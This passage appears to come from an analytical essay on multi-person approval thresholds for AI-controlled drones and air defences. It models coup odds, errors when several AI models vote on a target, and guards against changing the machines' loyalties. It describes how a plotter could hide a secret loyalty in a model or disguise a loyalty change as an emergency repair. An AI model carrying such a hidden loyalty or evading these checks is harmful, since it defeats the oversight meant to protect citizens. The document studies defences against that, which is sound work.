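A president is most likely to attempt a coup when he already controls the three executive officials. He then needs two of the four outsiders. If each outsider has a 5% chance of being corrupt, he has a 1.4% chance of succeeding. If a fourth minister under his control replaced one outsider, the president would need only one of the remaining three, and his chance of succeeding would rise to 14%.

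Raising the threshold to six would reduce that 14% to 0.7%. But if each official is unavailable 10% of the time, it would also increase the share of lawful orders blocked from 2.6% to 15%. Giving the seat to an outsider provides most of the same protection without blocking more lawful orders, provided she is as easy to reach as the minister and as willing to approve lawful orders.

If an official has died or doesn't respond, an alternate from the same institution takes over, and the threshold stays at five. If five people still can't approve, the drones stay at their base and the government relies on police and soldiers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar tentatively suggest going further and never letting autonomous weapons fire on a country's own citizens. Leaving the task to people restores the informal quorum, because many of them would have to obey the order.

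This fallback fails if the army has replaced most of its soldiers with machines. A blocked order could then leave the capital undefended, which would lower the cost ratio κ. If κ fell below about 0.13, requiring four approvals would be better than requiring five, even if the president controlled all three executives.

#### Intercepting missiles

Three officials can authorize defensive fire in a closed zone before an attack arrives, but they can't inspect every object that enters the zone. Four AI models from different suppliers could inspect each object, and the defences would fire only if at least three identified it as a missile or an attack drone.

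Suppose air defences fire only if at least three of four models identify the target as a missile, and each model mistakes 2% of missiles for airliners and 2% of airliners for missiles. If the models' errors are independent, the defences hold fire on 0.2% of missiles and fire on 0.003% of airliners. If any one model could stop a shot, the defences would fire on far fewer airliners but hold fire on 7.8% of missiles. If a shared flaw made all four models misidentify the same 1% of airliners, the defences would fire on about 300 times as many airliners under the three-model rule.

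Closing the airspace is therefore more important than adding a fifth model. If airliners or friendly aircraft have to cross the zone, a person with a separate source of information should approve each shot when there is time. If an attack begins before three officials have answered, the duty officer can allow firing in the zone for ten minutes, but only at incoming missiles and drones.

#### Changing the system's loyalties or rules

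To prevent a takeover like the one at Drift, the same threshold must apply to any change to the list of approvers, the permitted targets or the thresholds themselves, and to any training that could change whom the machines obey.

If the president controls the three executives, a six-approval rule means he also needs three of the four outsiders, which he would get about 0.05% of the time. Absences would block 15% of legitimate changes at the first vote, but the officials can usually vote again the next day. If absences are independent from day to day, three votes in a row would fail only 0.3% of the time. The officials should repeat a vote only if it failed because colleagues were absent. If they also repeated votes after refusals, a plotter could keep asking until he won.

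During the 14-day wait, separate teams should test the new version for hidden loyalties. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend recording a digital fingerprint of each model and storing copies in several places. Each base could then refuse to run any version whose fingerprint didn't match the one six officials approved. The three officials who can restore the old version should come from the old list of approvers, since a plotter may have filled the new list with allies.

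A fingerprint proves that nobody has altered the model since approval, but not that the model was safe when the officials approved it. If inspectors can't detect a secret loyalty, all seven officials could in good faith approve a machine that obeys someone else, and requiring more approvals wouldn't help. It would be safer to split the force among models from independent developers, so that one corrupted model couldn't control all of it, and to give every machine an off-switch that doesn't depend on its AI.

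The 14-day wait is also reasonable only if changes are rarely urgent. If an enemy is already exploiting a software flaw, three officials could switch off the affected part at once or restore an earlier version without the flaw. If neither is possible without leaving the country undefended, five officials could approve a repair that expires after three days unless six confirm it. That exception is dangerous because a plotter could disguise a change to the AI's loyalty as a repair, and inspectors would have only hours to find it.
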